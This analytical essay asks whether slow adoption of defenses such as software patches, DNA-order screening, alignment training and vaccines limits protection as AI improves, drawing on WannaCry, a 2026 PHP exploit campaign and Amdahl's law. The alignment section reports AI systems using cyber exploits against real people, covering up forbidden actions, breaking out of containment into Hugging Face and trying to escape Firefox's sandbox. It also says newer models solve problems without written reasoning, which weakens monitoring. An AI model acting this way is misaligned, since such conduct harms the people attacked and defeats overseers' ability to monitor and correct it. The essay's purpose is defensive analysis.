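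Developers can sometimes block a whole group of attacks with one change. Firefox's sandbox confines code from websites, but researchers had reported several ways to escape it by altering basic objects that the browser's more privileged code relied on. Mozilla froze those objects instead of fixing each route separately. Logs from its later tests show that AI models tried to escape this way many times and failed. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concedes that attackers need to find only one gap. But they usually have to get through several layers to take over Firefox, so one strong layer can make up for flaws in another.

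### Screening DNA orders

Some biological defenses also depend on only a few people. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and shared its genetic sequence, which let laboratories around the world look for it. This kind of detection is close to a best-shot defense, although each country still had to decide how to respond.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA needs somewhat more adopters, but far fewer than patching does. The firms in the industry's screening group estimate that they have about 80 percent of the market. If they are right, a better method for recognizing dangerous sequences could cover most orders once a few companies had installed it.

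A buyer with bad intentions can choose the supplier, and one who already knows which suppliers don't screen needs only one attempt. Even a buyer who picks suppliers at random, in proportion to their market share, can keep trying if a refusal has no other consequence. If suppliers that screen always refuse the order, the first attempt fails 80 percent of the time, but the chance of reaching a supplier that doesn't screen within five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent.

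Screening DNA orders stops a determined buyer only if every firm does it, because the buyer can go to any firm that doesn't. Better technology at the firms that already screen therefore adds little protection against such a buyer. Screening still stops careless buyers, and it would do more if firms reported refusals to each other or to the police, because each failed attempt would then put the buyer at risk of being caught. Desktop machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory make full coverage harder, because it also depends on their makers building in screening.

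### Defenses against misaligned AI

A misaligned AI system has goals or behavior that its developers didn't intend. The main defenses are training models to have better aims and monitoring them to catch bad behavior. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and each can change its training and monitoring without asking millions of people to install anything. If a reliable method existed and those companies wanted to use it, it could probably reach most of these models within a few releases.

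No such method exists yet. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the plans of an Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. For example, a model might learn to admit mistakes in conversation but still hide them during a long programming task.

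Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic already trains Claude extensively to behave well, so it is hard to blame these incidents on a failure to adopt alignment training. But Anthropic may not have applied known methods as carefully as it could have.

Monitoring has a similar problem, because a defense that developers have already adopted may be getting weaker. Developers can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which has helped them notice bad intentions. But according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is working on ways to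 monitor a model's internal activity directly.

More encouragingly, Anthropic found that some training carries over to very different situations, including training on documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that act admirably. Teaching a model why some actions are better than others seemed to work better than only showing it examples of good behavior. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested fixes for ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test the researchers had held back and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

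These ten problems already had public tests, so developers could tell whether a fix worked. Developers know much less about failures that no test measures, or that might appear only in more capable systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Missing knowledge therefore seems likely to limit these defenses more than slow adoption does.

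Adoption still matters even when only a few developers need to adopt a safeguard. If one dangerous system could harm everyone, the least careful developer determines the level of protection. If five developers each have an independent 95 percent chance of using a necessary safeguard, the chance that at least one doesn't is about 23 percent. Safeguards can be expensive or delay a release, so a company under competitive pressure might skip one it knows works. When a developer releases a model's weights, other people can also remove the safeguards from their own copies.

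Some protection against misaligned AI comes from outside the companies that build it. If containment fails, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, potential victims depend on ordinary computer security, which needs wide adoption.

### Where the adoption argument applies

The argument that slow adoption limits protection is weaker when one developer or provider can act for its users than when many people must each act.

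| Defense | Who has to act after the discovery | How well the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that organizations install themselves | Every organization, often on every machine | Strongly |
| Fixes to code built into devices | Device makers, then often owners | Strongly |
| Screening of DNA orders | Every supplier that a determined buyer could use | Strongly for the suppliers that don't yet screen |
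| Automatic browser updates | The browser maker | Weakly, except for old or unsupported computers |
| Fixes on a cloud provider's own servers | The provider | Weakly |
| Flaws removed before release | The developer | Hardly at all |
| Alignment training and monitoring | A few AI developers | Weakly, because reliable methods are still missing |

Even where slow adoption matters little, the developer's or provider's capacity can be the limit. Automatic updates can deliver a patch only after someone has had time to write it. Mozilla could put over 100 people to work on Firefox, but the volunteers who received Anthropic's reports often couldn't keep up.

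## Can advanced AI speed up the adoption of its own defenses?

If AI could check the reports that overwhelm volunteer maintainers, write patches and help people install them, a stronger model would help clear the backlog as well as add to it. AI already does a good deal of the checking and patch writing, and it has sped up some of the work around drug trials. There is much less evidence that it gets patches onto machines or vaccines to people sooner.

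### Checking reports

Better vulnerability reports take less time to check. Anthropic says models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. It also says maintainers used to get mostly worthless reports from language models and now get high-quality ones. But curl's developers rejected 19 of the 34 reports in one batch.

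Judging someone else's report of a flaw is a different skill from finding or fixing one. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested it in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the organizers sent out 13 reports, 8 real and 5 false. *SoK*, a study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that one system judged 10 of the 13 correctly and another judged 9. The winning system, from Team Atlanta, accepted two of the false reports. That system and some others could confirm a report only by finding an input that made the program fail, a method that can't show that a report is false.

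Those systems used models that are now old. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's security team considers Mythos Preview's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. The team was judging results on Cloudflare's own code, which it knows well.

### Writing patches that work

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on real C and Java programs in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. The agency's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, or 68 percent of the total, up from 25 percent at the semifinal a year earlier. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task.

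A patch can pass every automated test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 63 flaws to two simpler AI tools running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then had two people review the results. Of the patches that stopped the failure and passed the program's own tests, 38 percent from one tool and 46 percent from the other were wrong. The two highest-scoring teams in the competition did better, with 84 and 79 percent of their patches correct, but only 32 percent of the third-place team's were.

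In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They altered the code around each flaw so that a model couldn't repeat a fix it had seen in training. To test each patch, they generated related inputs that trigger the same flaw and checked whether the patch blocked them all. They also generated harmless inputs and checked whether the program still gave the right output. The table shows six of the eleven agents they tested. Codex, Claude Code and OpenHands are programs that let a model read files, edit them and run commands.

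| Agent | Stops the original crash | Also stops related crashes | Fully solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 82% | 59% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 81% | 58% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 76% | 57% |
| OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 72% | 48% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96% | 70% | 42% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 65% | 38% |

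Agents often patch the place where a program crashes instead of the mistake that caused the crash. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in software that runs Ruby programs. One part of the software stored a function's arguments in the wrong form, and another part crashed when it tried to read them. An agent added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped that crash, but the software still stored the arguments wrongly, and similar operations could still crash it.

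The 59 percent is probably too low for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper fix lies away from where the program crashes. They also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. But human reviewers found that about 7 percent of Codex's successful patches left part of the flaw in place.

### From a patch to a protected machine

People still review the security patches written by Google DeepMind's AI agent, CodeMender. In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (October 2025) reported that 72 of its fixes had gone into open-source projects in six months, all after human review. Since July 2026, Google has attached CodeMender patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free service that tests open-source programs by feeding them many inputs. According to Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, the system checks that each patch compiles,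 stops the crash and doesn't break the program's tests. Google engineers also review the patches while the service is in beta. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches have taken maintainers more time than they saved, and they don't say what share of CodeMender's patches maintainers accept.

The largest count comes from companies using Claude Security, which patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but that figure doesn't show how many of the patches would have passed a test like PatchBench. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* that an October update added recurring scans and automatic tracking of fixes, and that the tool can now spot flaws that come back. Mosk found that large vendors with Mythos also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before while disclosing many more.

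*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts the time developers have to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic publishes it from 90 days to 30, starting with reports received in January 2027. Anthropic shortened the deadline partly because models can help write the fix, and partly because someone else's model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. It will send a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software. The new deadline is still poor evidence that maintainers can meet it, since some serious flaws have already passed the 90-day limit without public disclosure.

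Organizations will also have less time to install patches before the full technical details come out. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch is released before sharing them, instead of 45. An organization that takes 43 days to patch, the median Verizon reports, would have finished two days before the details came out under the old rule but will finish 13 days after under the new one.

AI has done less to speed up installation. In 2025 Microsoft announced an agent that ranks the vulnerabilities on a company's computers and can speed up Windows updates once an administrator approves. This could save the administrator some reading, but the company would still have to test the update and find a time to restart its machines. Microsoft's announcement doesn't measure how much time the agent saves.

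### Trials, factories and regulators

Some of the best evidence in medicine comes from a randomized trial published in 2025 by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Researchers divided about 4,500 candidates for a heart failure study into two groups. Staff searched one group's medical records for people who qualified, and staff helped by a language model searched the other's. The study enrolled 35 patients from the group with AI help and 19 from the other. Faster enrollment can shorten a trial that is waiting for patients, but the Covid vaccine trials also had to wait for participants to catch the virus, and enrolling people faster wouldn't have shortened that wait.

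AI can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A method from the company Unlearn.AI, which the European Medicines Agency accepted for some trials in 2022, uses a model to predict how each patient would do without the drug. Researchers can then account for some of the differences between patients that would otherwise hide the drug's effect. If the correlation between predicted and actual results is *r*, the trial needs about 1 − *r*² times as many patients, so a correlation of 0.5 cuts the number by a quarter.

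Other estimates of time saved come from the companies themselves. Pfizer says a machine learning tool helped get its Covid vaccine data ready for review 22 hours after the trial reached the required number of cases, and that this saved a month. Novo Nordisk says that with Claude it can draft a clinical study report in about ten minutes instead of more than ten weeks. People still have to check the draft, so the full report won't come ten weeks sooner.

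There is less evidence about manufacturing. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, running experiments in an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of making a test protein by 40 percent. A cheaper production method is useful, but Covid vaccine makers also lacked vial-filling plants and trained staff.

In June 2025 the FDA gave its employees an AI assistant called Elsa, which can summarize side effects and help review trial plans. When the agency announced its plans for AI, it quoted a scientist as saying that some review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. Weeks after the launch, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies. Neither account shows whether the FDA now approves anything sooner.

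### Why a faster step may save little time

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a computation helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. This is now called Amdahl's law, and it applies to any series of steps. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the new time, as a share of the old, is

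(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*.

Suppose a process takes 300 days, 60 of which are analysis. If the analysis becomes ten times as fast, it takes 6 days, and the whole process takes 246 days, or 18 percent less time.

| Change | Total days | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis twice as fast | 270 | 10% |
| Analysis ten times as fast | 246 | 18% |
| Analysis a hundred times as fast | 240.6 | 19.8% |
| Analysis takes no time | 240 | 20% |
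| Analysis unchanged, but a 120-day step becomes unnecessary | 180 | 40% |

Once today's models have made the analysis ten times as fast, a future model that speeds it up another tenfold saves only 5.4 more days, so a delay in that model would do little harm at this step.

A small percentage can still matter a lot. If Pfizer's estimate is right, its tool shortened an effort of about a year by roughly 8 percent, at a time when Covid was killing thousands of people a day. The law assumes that the steps run one after another and that speeding up one doesn't change the others. If analysts who finish early can help with a slower step, the process speeds up more than the formula predicts. But if the analysis was already running alongside something slower, speeding it up saves no time.

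### Writing software and shipping it

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured something similar among more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub. They matched programmers who started using an AI tool with similar programmers from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how much each group's output changed.

With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, programmers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

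Demirer and colleagues attribute the fading gains to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For illustration, suppose that code *x* and later human work *h* both start at 1 and count equally. In this kind of model, final output is

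(0.5*x*^(−3) + 0.5*h*^(−3))^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent.

New software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to find them.

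These results are too pessimistic for defense because security patches differ from new apps. A Firefox patch already has about 200 million users to receive it. One release can also contain many fixes, so a count of releases would miss most of Mozilla's work when it put 271 fixes into a single version. The study covers little of the software that companies write for their own use. Programmers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, although the comparison was designed to reduce that problem.

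Better tools increased the number of releases, by 10 percent with autocomplete alone and by about 30 percent with all three generations together. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are mechanical tasks people have to do because AI isn't good at them, and a better model could take over some of them.

### Removing a step altogether

AI could also make a slow step unnecessary. CodeMender, for example, has added instructions to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler inserts checks on memory use. In 2023 attackers used a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner clicking anything. Popa and Flynn say the checks would have made it impossible to exploit that flaw and most others like it in the protected code. People still have to install the new version once, but they would then need fewer urgent patches for libwebp.

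In formal verification, programmers write a specification of exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code always meets it. Researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. AI could make such proofs much less work. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, and it doesn't protect an old hospital scanner until someone replaces the scanner's software.

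The medical equivalent is a drug that works against a whole family of viruses and has been tested in trials before an outbreak. Remdesivir partly fit this description. Researchers had already tested it against Ebola, so they knew a fair amount about its safety when Covid appeared, and the FDA authorized it in May 2020, seven months before the first vaccine. But advance approval for one disease doesn't guarantee that a drug works against a related one, as the mpox trials of tecovirimat showed.

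### Two views of the limits

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the work of turning those methods into products, and the time people and organizations take to adapt. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call product development, changes to how organizations work, and regulation "speed limits" on AI's economic impact. They argue that a more capable model doesn't remove these limits, partly because developers often have to learn from real use. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to put cars on the road, collect data and improve them before they could safely expand, and each round took time because mistakes could kill people.

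Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts many of the same limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Experiments on cells and animals take time, data may be missing, and laws and habits slow progress. But he expects intelligence to find ways around such obstacles over time, and predicts that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. He is less confident that the benefits will spread quickly to poor countries. He also has a financial interest in people believing the forecast.

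They disagree most clearly about trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs have weak effects, which are hard to detect. Weaker effects do require larger trials. Suppose half of patients recover without treatment. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that raises this to 60 percent, a trial needs about 385 patients in each group. If the drug raises it to 80 percent, about 36 are enough. Safety testing is harder to speed up. Even if 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular serious side effect, researchers can be only about 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than 1 person in 1,000.

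AI-designed drugs haven't yet shown the large effects that Amodei's argument depends on. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety. About 40 percent succeeded in phase 2, which tests for signs that a drug works. That is close to the historical average. Only ten drugs had finished phase 2, so this is weak evidence against Amodei, and it is weaker still because he has much stronger systems in mind.

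### Better models, or wider use of the ones we have?

A delay in frontier AI would slow these gains only where they depend on better models. Patch writing partly depends on them. With the same OpenHands tools, the share of PatchBench tasks solved rose from 42 percent with GPT-5 to 58 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting Codex spend up to five times as much money on each task raised its score by only about two points. The tools around a model matter too. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 57 percent of tasks in Claude Code but 48 percent in OpenHands. That gap is nearly as large as the improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.8.

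Results from DARPA's competition give more support for wider use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could correctly patch about half of the planted flaws when used in simple tools under good conditions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic methods would have finished in the top three, because several rivals crashed or stopped working during the competition. But systems engineered for one model can go out of date. When Shen and colleagues ran the top three competition systems with newer models, all three did worse than Codex.

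Better models could help most by reducing the need for review. Suppose a maintainer takes four hours to write a patch and one hour to review someone else's. Writing 100 patches takes 400 hours. If AI writes them and 59 percent are right, the maintainer spends 100 hours reviewing and 164 hours rewriting the other 41, for a total of 264. If 90 percent are right, the total falls to 140 hours, including 100 for review. Perfect patches would save only 40 more hours unless the maintainer trusted them enough to skip review. Delaying a model whose patches could be trusted that much would also delay the time saved on review. Developers might also shorten review without a new model by building better automatic tests of the kind PatchBench uses.

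In medicine, the measured gains so far come from models that are already old. The heart failure study used a version of GPT-4 to recruit patients, and Pfizer's tool dates from 2020. Other hospitals and companies could copy both during a halt in training. But developing a drug so effective that a small trial can prove it works, or one that stops a whole family of viruses, probably requires better models than today's.

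Installing patches is the step that depends least on frontier progress. An organization that doesn't know which computers it owns could list them with existing software, and many of the remaining steps require permission, money or a time to restart the machines. Demirer and colleagues expect both future models and wider use of existing tools to determine how much the human bottlenecks in software ease. Wider use probably matters more for patches that organizations install themselves, but a more reliable model could make a large difference for open-source maintainers, who still have to review every fix.

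## Do attackers face the same delays as defenders?

Before a hospital installs a patch, someone has to test it, approve it and find a night when the machines can restart. A criminal trying to break in doesn't need anyone's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A model that most hospitals aren't ready to use could therefore still help people attack them.

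### What slows attackers down

Attackers who know about a flaw still have to write an exploit that works on real machines, find victims that have the flaw, and get from the first machine to something worth stealing. This takes skill, and often money, rented servers or stolen passwords.

A campaign from October 2026 shows some of the work an attack involves. The attacker used the two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, against a type of firewall that runs PHP. The security company Dream recovered the attacker's logs and tools and suspects a Chinese group. According to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), the attacker found about 19,000 firewalls through a search engine for internet-connected devices and cut the list to about 5,000. It then kept only those in four countries and checked which ones its exploits fit, which left 240 targets. It broke into 24 of them.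 PHP2Shell didn't give full control of a firewall, so the attacker combined it with a flaw in Linux.

Attackers can skip much of the testing that slows defenders. Two of the 24 firewalls appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government, and one of those crashed during the attack and stayed offline. The attacker lost a valuable target, but a company whose patch destroyed half the firewalls it was installed on would be in far more trouble. An attacker can also do well with a success rate of one in ten, which would leave a defender with most machines unprotected.

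AI can shorten some of this work. Dream found signs that the attacker had used Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but these signs don't show how much of the work the tools did. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe intruders used an AI-powered framework called ARTEX in recent breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

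Defenders have some advantages too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that tools for finding flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and that they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test. That access helps defenders find flaws in their own software, but it does much less to get patches onto customers' machines.

### Biological attacks take laboratory work

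Someone planning a biological attack has to get materials and access to specialized equipment, and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from written instructions. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. The strain was a harmless one used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

Amdahl's law also applies to attackers. If a project takes 500 days and 100 of them go into working out what to do, an AI that answers every question instantly saves at most a fifth of the time. But this calculation understates the danger from people who would have failed without AI, because its advice could turn an impossible project into one that takes 400 days.

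Toner thought AI developers could already foresee models helping novices make known pathogens, and cited OpenAI's assessment that its models were close to being able to do this.

A biological attacker also avoids the slowest steps in vaccine development. The attacker doesn't have to run a trial with 30,000 volunteers or satisfy a regulator, and a contagious pathogen copies itself, so there are no 300 million vials to fill. Laboratory work slows both sides, but these later steps mostly slow defenders. Governments can slow attackers further, for example by tracking who buys dangerous materials, and this works whether or not the attacker uses AI.

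### When both sides use AI

For software, the delays on the two sides are easy to compare. Suppose a patch comes out on day 0, attackers have a working exploit *X* days later, and an organization installs the patch after *I* days. The organization is exposed for

*I* − *X* days, or zero if that is negative.

With Verizon's median of 43 days for installation and 30 days for the exploit, exposure lasts 13 days. If AI cuts the exploit time to one day and halves the installation time, exposure rises to 20.5 days, so the defender is worse off even though both sides have adopted AI.

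| Case | Days to install | Days to exploit | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 43 | 30 | 13 |
| AI helps only the attacker | 43 | 1 | 42 |
| AI helps both, but the attacker more | 21.5 | 1 | 20.5 |
| Both become twice as fast | 21.5 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Installation becomes three times as fast | 14.3 | 1 | 13.3 |
| Attack starts a week before the patch | 21.5 | −7 | 28.5 |

The defender loses in the third row because the attacker speeds up thirty times and the defender only twice. This is plausible because writing an exploit is mostly programming, which AI does well, while much of the installation time is spent waiting for approval or a chance to restart. If both sides had become twice as fast, exposure would have halved.

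The attacker in the third row has little left to gain, though. Cutting exploit time from one day to one hour adds less than a day of exposure, while halving installation time again removes almost eleven days. So if attacks started only after a patch came out, later improvements in AI could help defenders more than attackers. This argument is weaker in the last row, where the attacker finds the flaw first and doesn't have to wait for the patch.

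An attacker who has an exploit sooner can also reach more machines. In Qualys' data, about twice as many vulnerabilities were still open 7 days after CISA listed them as after 28 days, so being ready three weeks sooner roughly doubles the number of targets.

### What a negative exploitation time means

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, tracks the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that it was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that the first attack came a week before the patch on average. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

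The average time from patch to attack can be negative even when most attacks start after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, eight of them 5 days after the patch and two 60 days before it. The average is (8 × 5 − 2 × 60)/10, or minus 8 days, but organizations that patched within four days would have avoided eight of the ten attacks.

A few extreme cases can change such an average greatly. Mandiant excluded 15 outliers from its 2023 figure, and including them would have raised the average from five days to 47. The average also covers only exploited flaws, which are a small minority, so it wouldn't change if defenders found and fixed a thousand flaws that nobody ever attacks.

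Even so, the trend is bad for an organization that relies on patching alone. When an attack starts a week before the patch, installing the patch the day it comes out still leaves a week of exposure. Preventing that exposure requires finding the flaw before the attacker does, which depends more on capability than on adoption. Firms with access to Mythos had a lower share of zero-days, which offers some hope of this, although the number of zero-days didn't clearly fall.

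### WannaCry

In 2017, defenders had about two months to prevent one of the most damaging attacks of the decade. Microsoft released a patch on March 14 for a flaw in how Windows shares files. The US National Security Agency had secretly built an exploit for the flaw, called EternalBlue, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on April 14. On May 12, the WannaCry worm began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts.

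The patch was 59 days old by then. If half of the remaining machines get a patch every 43 days, as in the earlier example, about 39 percent would still have been unpatched on May 12, compared with 98 percent the day after its release. By this rough estimate, most machines were patched within the two months, but the rest were enough for a global outbreak. Some victims used Windows XP, for which Microsoft offered a free patch only after the attack began, but most infected machines ran Windows 7, which had had a patch since March.

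The security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry's spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. On June 27, 46 days after WannaCry made front pages around the world, another attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so it reached some victims who had installed the patch. But some machines still didn't have the patch, despite the extra time and the clear warning.

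### The PHP emergency of October 2026

An outside audit found one of the two PHP flaws in 2024. PHP's developers argued over how to fix it, because each option risked breaking existing websites or add-ons, and nobody then knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. The PHP Foundation says that work on a fix stalled and restarted repeatedly over months (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). On August 11, 2026, after reviews with AI tools, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws. The report showed how dangerous they were, and the foundation's security team made fixing them its top priority.

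The fix came out 71 days later, on October 21. The biggest web hosts had received it earlier, in secret, so they could protect their customers first. In the last few days, the secret began to leak through rumors on social media and a video of the exploit that Calif published by accident, and the foundation moved its announcement forward by a day. The security firm Chainguard also released the fix early, which let attackers study it while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

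*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17, four days before the patch, rather than the twelve hours that Ezra and Zhang give. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Many website operators spent October 21 working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch, and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to theirs. Some defenders could block attacks without patching PHP. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company had a rule in place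 to filter out malicious requests almost four hours before the official fix.

The expected wave of break-ins didn't follow. By October 22, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). No public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP setup.

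Later findings suggest that week was less quiet than it first seemed. Most of the 24 firewall break-ins that Dream discovered occurred on October 23 and 24, two or three days after the patch and shortly before the October 26 reports of no mass exploitation. CISA added the flaws to its catalog on October 26 and gave federal agencies until October 29 to install the patches, by which time the attacker had been inside some firewalls for days. But known successes remained few. By October 28, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 attempts and only two successes, both against GreyNoise's own deliberately vulnerable servers. A day later, the count of successes had risen to six.

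Attackers also have plenty of time left. VirusTotal, a Google service that analyzes malware, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions too old to get the fix. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. On November 23, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a new flaw that reopened the same route into a server, so even operators who had patched promptly in October had more work to do.

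### When do defenders use extra time?

Defenders had two months to prepare before WannaCry and still suffered a disaster, while most PHP users had no time and got through October with little known damage. The simplest explanation is that EternalBlue was a reliable exploit that anyone could download, while attackers had to tailor PHP2Shell to each type of target. Whittaker attributes the outcome partly to luck. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted, but nobody could be sure on October 21 that a reliable exploit wouldn't appear the next day.

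Preparation probably helped too. The PHP Foundation and the big hosts used their 71 days well. They were a fairly small group that had seen a working attack and agreed on a date. The many organizations that hadn't patched Windows in May 2017 each had to act separately, and most had no deadline.

The developers knew about one of the flaws in 2024 but did little about it before August 2026 because they didn't know how bad it was. A working exploit, found with the help of AI, showed them. If those AI tools had arrived a year later, the fix might well have come a year later too. Whether attackers would also have needed another year depends on how whoever was exploiting the flaws on October 17 learned of them. If they stole the details, they relied on Calif's discovery. If they found the flaws independently, a later discovery by defenders could have given them much longer to use PHP2Shell.

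Two cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered. The number of PHP servers still unpatched in December would be a better measure of adoption than the number of break-ins.

### Adaptation buffers

Defenders can also prepare for a kind of attack before they know which flaws it will use. Toner calls the time available for this an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous AI capability and ends when the capability becomes widely available, including to people who want to misuse it.

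Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to postpone its end with limited restrictions, such as keeping the most capable models private for months or years after they are built. The second is to make it begin earlier through better forecasting, for example with the trials AI companies run to measure how much their models help people with tasks involved in making biological weapons.

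Suppose researchers foresee in January that AI will soon be able to carry out a certain attack, and by the following January anyone can download a model capable of it. Defenders then have a 12-month buffer. If hospitals need 18 months to prepare, they will be unprotected for six. Delaying the model's release by three months would halve that gap, and foreseeing the attack three months earlier as well would close it. But this works only if the hospitals start preparing when the forecast comes out, because the buffer doesn't help them if they wait for the first attack.

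Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. That is long enough for a typical organization to install a patch, but far too short to replace old hospital scanners or develop most vaccines, so early forecasts matter more than brief restrictions for those defenses. Toner warns that this buffer can vanish if someone discovers a technique that makes already public models much better at hacking, and that several new threats might arrive at once. The buffer strategy is meant to counter human misuse, and Toner is much less confident that it would help against AI systems that escape human control.

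A delay in frontier AI lengthens the buffer only for capabilities that no model has yet. Toner distinguishes controlling the frontier, which takes ever larger computing clusters to reach, from controlling a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reproduce every year. A task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. If every leading developer stopped training stronger models for a year, attacks that need a model better than today's best would probably come later. But other developers could keep building cheaper models that match today's best, and people could keep finding better ways to use the models they already have. A hospital would get more time to prepare for the next generation of attacks, but little or no extra time for attacks that existing models can carry out.

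## Which policies speed adoption, and can they replace faster AI?

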